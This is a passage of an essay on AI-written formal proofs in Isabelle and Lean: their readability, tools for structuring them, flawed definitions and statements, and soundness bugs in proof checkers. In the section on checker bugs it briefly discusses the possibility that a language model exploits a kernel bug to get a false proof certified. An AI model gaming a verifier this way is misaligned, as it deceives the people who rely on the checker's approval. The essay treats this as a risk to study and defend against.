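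The team's own reviewers called the whole "correct but rough". Isabelle had accepted all of it, and it took human readers to find the faults. Many proofs were longer than necessary because nobody went back to compress them. More seriously, some definitions were too weak. The definition of a topology on a set X did not require open sets to be subsets of X, so {1} could count as an open set in a space whose only point is 0. The theorems were still correct because each included extra assumptions that filled the gap, but anyone who reused the definitions without those assumptions could go wrong. A lemma labelled with Munkres's number 23.1 only unfolded the definition of connectedness.

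Kaliszyk lists "ugly" formal proofs among the problems still to solve. One of his slides links to a file from the topology project under the heading "It is rude to show AI output to people".

### Converted tactic scripts

Apply2Isar, the tool that turns tactic scripts into Isar, uses no language model. Of the 4,461 scripts that Binder and colleagues gave it, it converted 4,014 completely and 376 in part, and failed on 71. It could handle long scripts, the longest with over 350 commands. Most partial conversions happen because a script can leave a value open for a later command to fill in. If a rule derives Q(b) from P(x) for any x, applying it leaves the goal P(?), with x to be chosen later. An Isar "have" line needs a definite claim, so the tool leaves that part as a script.

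The results also depend heavily on the material. In a large collection on groups, rings and modules, 99 per cent of the conversions were complete, but in a collection about datatype operations only 28 per cent were (49 of 177).

The converted text is structured, and it also seems more readable than the script, because it at least contains the intermediate goals. In an earlier version of their paper, Binder and colleagues also maintained that it is more readable, but admitted that it has "a rather inhuman, machine-like quality".

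But those goals are whatever Isabelle had left after each command, and the tool doesn't group them by purpose. In the paper's running example, a fact C is used only to prove B2. The handwritten version puts C in a nested block inside the proof of B2, while the tool prints both in one flat list, so the reader has to follow the labels to see the connection. This is easy with four claims, but with a hundred the reader would have to work to reconstruct the plan of the proof, much as before, though with better information.

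Binder and colleagues also tried using Claude to convert proof scripts. They judged its successful conversions arguably more natural than those of their own tool, Apply2Isar, but found it slow and sometimes unreliable. Claude failed on a five-command script from Isabelle's library that Apply2Isar converts without difficulty. One command in that script proves four of seven goals and alters the other three. They did not compare the two systematically or ask readers which output they understood better.

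### Structure as an aid to the machine

Paulson thinks that structured proofs help models as well as people. He found that Claude ported proofs from Lean well but needed "lots of hints" with HOL Light, because HOL Light proofs "have less structure and are much longer". In his April 2026 post, he argues that AI can easily translate legible structured proofs from one proof assistant to another, and that the choice of system therefore no longer matters much.

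The topology project gives his view some support. Its routine works only because a structured proof can have gaps. Isabelle can check that the intermediate claims lead to the theorem before anyone has proved them, and Sledgehammer can then fill the gaps in any order. In a tactic script, each command acts on the proof state left by the previous one, so an author can't simply skip the middle. Kaliszyk counts a "proof language suited to repair" among the things that worked in Isabelle.

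Still, autoformalisation evidently does not need structure of this kind. Harrison has been using language models in much the same way with HOL Light, whose library consists mostly of scripts, and Bryant and colleagues report that his work covers an entire probability textbook. Anthropic formalised the whole of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean around the start of September 2026, which "hardly caused a stir", according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

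Paulson's evidence on translation is weaker than he makes it sound. His smoothest port, of the optional stopping theorem, started from a Lean proof that he reproduces on his slides. The proof has some indented blocks and a few stated facts, but most of it is a tactic script with long stretches of bare commands. It is not very legible by his own standard, yet Claude translated it without help. However, the proof is fairly short and has English comments explaining each theorem, either of which could have made the translation easier. To separate these effects, someone would have to port the same theorem twice, once from a script and once from a structured proof of similar length.

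## Whether anyone needs to read a proof that has been checked

Cleaning up machine-written proofs is wasted effort if nobody needs to read them, and there is a good case for leaving them unread. People get tired and skip steps when they read a long proof, while a kernel checks every inference. Once the kernel has accepted a proof, having a person read it adds very little confidence that it is correct. But the kernel can't check whether the theorem means what its users think it means, so on this view people should read the statement and the definitions behind it, not the proof.

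The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues this way about software in *Prediction* (2025). His example is seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Kleppmann expects language models to make such proofs cheap. If a model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. People would write only the specification, a precise account of what the program should do, and would ignore the generated code as they now ignore a compiler's output.

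Kleppmann's comparison is about programs, but it fits proofs even better. People trust compiled code because the compiler has a good record, and hardly anyone checks each piece of output. But a proof assistant checks every proof, whoever wrote it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, makes the same point in the abstract of his talk *Lean* (2026), where he says that with a machine-checked proof "you do not need to trust the author".

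In *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI*, though, de Moura insists that someone must still read the definitions and theorem statements in their formal version. If a stranger claims a famous result, an AI's summary of the statement could be wrong at the point that matters. He also wants the proofs to be compact and well structured, partly because such proofs make better training data for AI.

The length of machine-written proofs is another reason not to read them. In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), the mathematician Scott Armstrong reports that he and his collaborators formalised a well-known theorem about the equations of fluid flow in roughly 48 hours, producing 414,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, reading them would take about 29 forty-hour weeks. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, which would take more than seventeen years to read at the same pace.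 Kevin Buzzard reports in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he ran out of memory when he tried to compile that proof, and Anthropic had to give him access to a machine with 96 cores.

In his 2026 workshop slides, Paulson asks whether mathematicians should treat AI proofs as programmers have treated compiled code since the 1950s, running it without looking at it. He gives four reasons why they shouldn't:

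- Programming languages are precise, but mathematical texts contain gaps and errors.
- Assembler, the low-level code that compilers produce, is unreadable, but formal proofs don't have to be.
- A language model might exploit a bug in the proof assistant.
- People demand more from a proof than a computer's approval.

He concludes, "We must inspect auto-generated proofs and make them readable." For a proof as long as Armstrong's, people can follow this advice only for selected parts.

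### Gaps and errors in the source

A compiler's output is either right or wrong because the source program has an exact meaning. A model that formalises a textbook, however, has to work out what the author meant, and if it guesses wrong, the kernel may certify a theorem that nobody intended.

Buzzard gives an example of how easily this happens. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean by writing that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement fails when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any proof of it.

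A competent reader would notice this mistake in the statement without reading any proof. So the danger Paulson describes is mainly a reason to read statements and definitions, as Kleppmann and de Moura already recommend.

That can be a big job in itself. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relied on over 10,000 lines of new code, because Lean's main library, Mathlib, lacked the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists several infinite families and 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated code contain the definitions it needs, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

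He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof can be evidence about its own statement because some errors would make the statement false. If a faulty definition described the wrong group, the list would lack a real sporadic group, the theorem would be false, and no proof should exist. But a definition that let in too many groups could leave the theorem true and even make it easier to prove, so someone has to read the definitions to rule that out.

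Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted around 38 of 290 cases in which the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

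Reading a proof can occasionally help expose a bad statement. A model asked to settle the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem would presumably refute it by setting a, b and c to 0, and anyone who read that would see what had gone wrong. The mistake would be much harder to spot in a proof of several hundred thousand lines.

A reader also has to know the subject. Dmitriy Traytel, an Isabelle developer, had Claude formalise a new result in financial mathematics by his second cousin and two co-authors. After three weeks he had a finished proof of over 100,000 lines. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (2026), a guest post on Paulson's blog, Traytel calls himself "quite clueless" about the field. His cousin is much better placed to judge whether the definitions are right, but can do so only if someone outside the Isabelle community can read them.

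If a published proof is wrong but its theorem is true, a model may find another proof, and the kernel will accept it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that something like this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up. They find that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Lean's check shows that the theorem is true, but not that the argument in the paper is correct.

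They also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no algorithm can solve. That result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so it can't be used to estimate how often models mistranslate ordinary papers, and their examples are more useful. To find out whether a written argument is sound, someone has to compare it with the formal proof, which is far easier if the formal proof is readable. Here Paulson's point does support reading proofs, though only for people who care about the particular argument as well as the theorem.

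### Source code and object code

Paulson's contrast with assembler shows that people can read formal proofs, but not that they need to. It also shows that the compiler analogy compares proofs with the wrong kind of code. Stan Letovsky, who wrote a thesis on program understanding in the 1980s, points out in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that proofs and programs are closely linked and that Lean is in effect a programming language. The text that a person or model writes is then more like source code, and the natural counterpart of compiled code is the proof object, which nobody proposes to read.

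Programmers constantly read source code because they have to fix and extend it. For his thesis, Letovsky analysed what programmers said aloud while doing this kind of maintenance. But Kleppmann expects people to stop reading source code too, once a model can write it and prove it correct. If models also maintain the proofs, people will have even less practical need to read them.

Readable proofs may also be getting easier to produce, in which case even a modest benefit would justify the effort. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a complaint that most, and perhaps all, of OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts. "Lance", presumably the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, asked Claude for a better-written version of one of them, and Claude produced it. A formal proof is in one way harder to rewrite than an ordinary paper like that one, because the new version has to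 pass the kernel, but that check also protects the reader from mistakes introduced in the rewriting.

### Bugs in the checker

A soundness bug is a flaw that lets a proof assistant certify a false statement. Paulson has usually played down this danger. In his January 2026 post *Broken Proofs and Broken Provers*, he finds such bugs rare and of little practical effect. In a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz and Mark, he wrote, "I have never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs". He had seen plenty spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. His experience is therefore a better reason to read definitions than to worry about the kernel.

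Language models have changed the risk, because they are good at finding bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof got past Lean's kernel because of a bug, and past a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because of an unrelated one. According to de Moura's (2026) *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction three days later, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report.

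In his response, *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson blames the size of the kernel and doesn't recommend reading proofs. Lean's kernel has built-in support for complicated kinds of definition, whereas Isabelle derives them outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the derivation can't lead to a contradiction. He suggests HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone mainly concerned with soundness, and names Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, as the ultimate choice.

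He also cites the episode as an argument against proof objects, which he compares to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that it doesn't work either. This is a little unfair to independent checking. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof.

Reading a checked proof could in principle help expose a bug in the proof checker. A false result needs a faulty step, and in a structured proof that step may appear as a claim that a reader finds hard to believe. A reader of a Collatz disproof would look for a number that never reaches 1, or at least an argument that one exists. But the bug might equally be used to "prove" a plausible lemma in the middle of a very long proof, where few people would question it.

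Adding more checkers is a much easier remedy. Lean now comes with several, including con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Its guarantee still depends on Lean's ordinary kernel, which checked the consistency proof, on the assumption that a form of set theory is consistent, and on the absence of bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce that last risk, the developers made a second version in another language, Rust.

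In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, tells how mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The worry on Paulson's slide is reasonable, but it supports verified checkers more than readable proofs.

### What people want from a proof

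In verified software, almost all the value of a proof comes from the computer's check. The owner of a program wants to know that it meets its specification, and few people would read 200,000 lines of proof about seL4 to learn why it does. Reading the specification matters a great deal, and the proof may matter when the program changes, but otherwise reading the proof adds little.

Some mathematicians also put reliability first. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture, says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. An engineer who relies on a theorem, or a mathematician who needs it for one step of a longer proof, can often do without the explanation. Even Paulson, who holds that a proof has to convince mathematicians, worried about correctness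 when he could not vouch for the ported optional stopping theorem.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a good test of what researchers want once correctness is hardly in doubt. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a certain kind of logical formula true. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm needs time 2^(cn). In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm whose running time is, apart from a smaller factor, 2 raised to a power of the order of

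n · log log n / √(log n)

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so for large enough n this power is smaller than cn, whatever c is. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and still 1/2 when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. Unless the constants are very favourable, nobody will use this algorithm to solve real problems faster. It is interesting because it disproves the hypothesis, which removes the support for many other results, and because of the idea that made it possible.

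OpenAI supplied a Lean proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted their own proofs within days, aiming for simplicity instead of the best bound. Fortnow had not verified the result but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. He recommended O'Donnell's paper to readers who wanted to understand the proof. OpenAI also arranged for three complexity theorists to verify and study its proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who had introduced the hypothesis in 1999.

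So at least some experts wanted more than a computer check, as Paulson says. Claude discovered Anthropic's separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and the result has a Lean formalisation, but the site that hosts it labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

But O'Donnell and Kintali wrote ordinary papers, and Fortnow didn't send his readers to the Lean proof. A defender of unread formal proofs could accept everything Paulson says about understanding and still rely on an unreadable formal proof for certainty and a well-written paper for explanation.

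Harrison disliked this kind of split, and the two parts don't always match. OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper on 3-SAT, so the check doesn't cover the paper's exact result. Bastounis and colleagues say that in the Navier–Stokes case the two parts use different arguments. A readable formal proof avoids this problem, though it might still explain the argument less well than a good paper, as Paulson's comparison with Hardy showed. The benefit is greatest for a new and complicated argument that no expert has yet rewritten.

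People may also come to understand a formal proof by working on it, as well as by reading it. Filippo Nuccio, one of Mathlib's maintainers, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that people understand mathematics better by formalising it, and that their formalisations are scientific output whose content is this understanding. If much of the benefit comes from doing the work, someone who tidies a machine's proof may get some of it, but someone who only runs the kernel gets none.

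It is less clear how many mathematicians will make the effort. theHigherGeometer quotes a forecast that people will eventually read the AI proofs, fix them if necessary and write enlightening accounts of them, but that this will take time. In *Blog posts from 2026*, the set theorist Asaf Karagila says that a month after OpenAI's release, most people he had talked to were in no particular rush to read the papers, and mathematicians were debating whether to decipher the papers and Lean proofs or just move on. This is one person's impression, and he also describes annoyance at what OpenAI had done, which may have put readers off as much as the proofs did.
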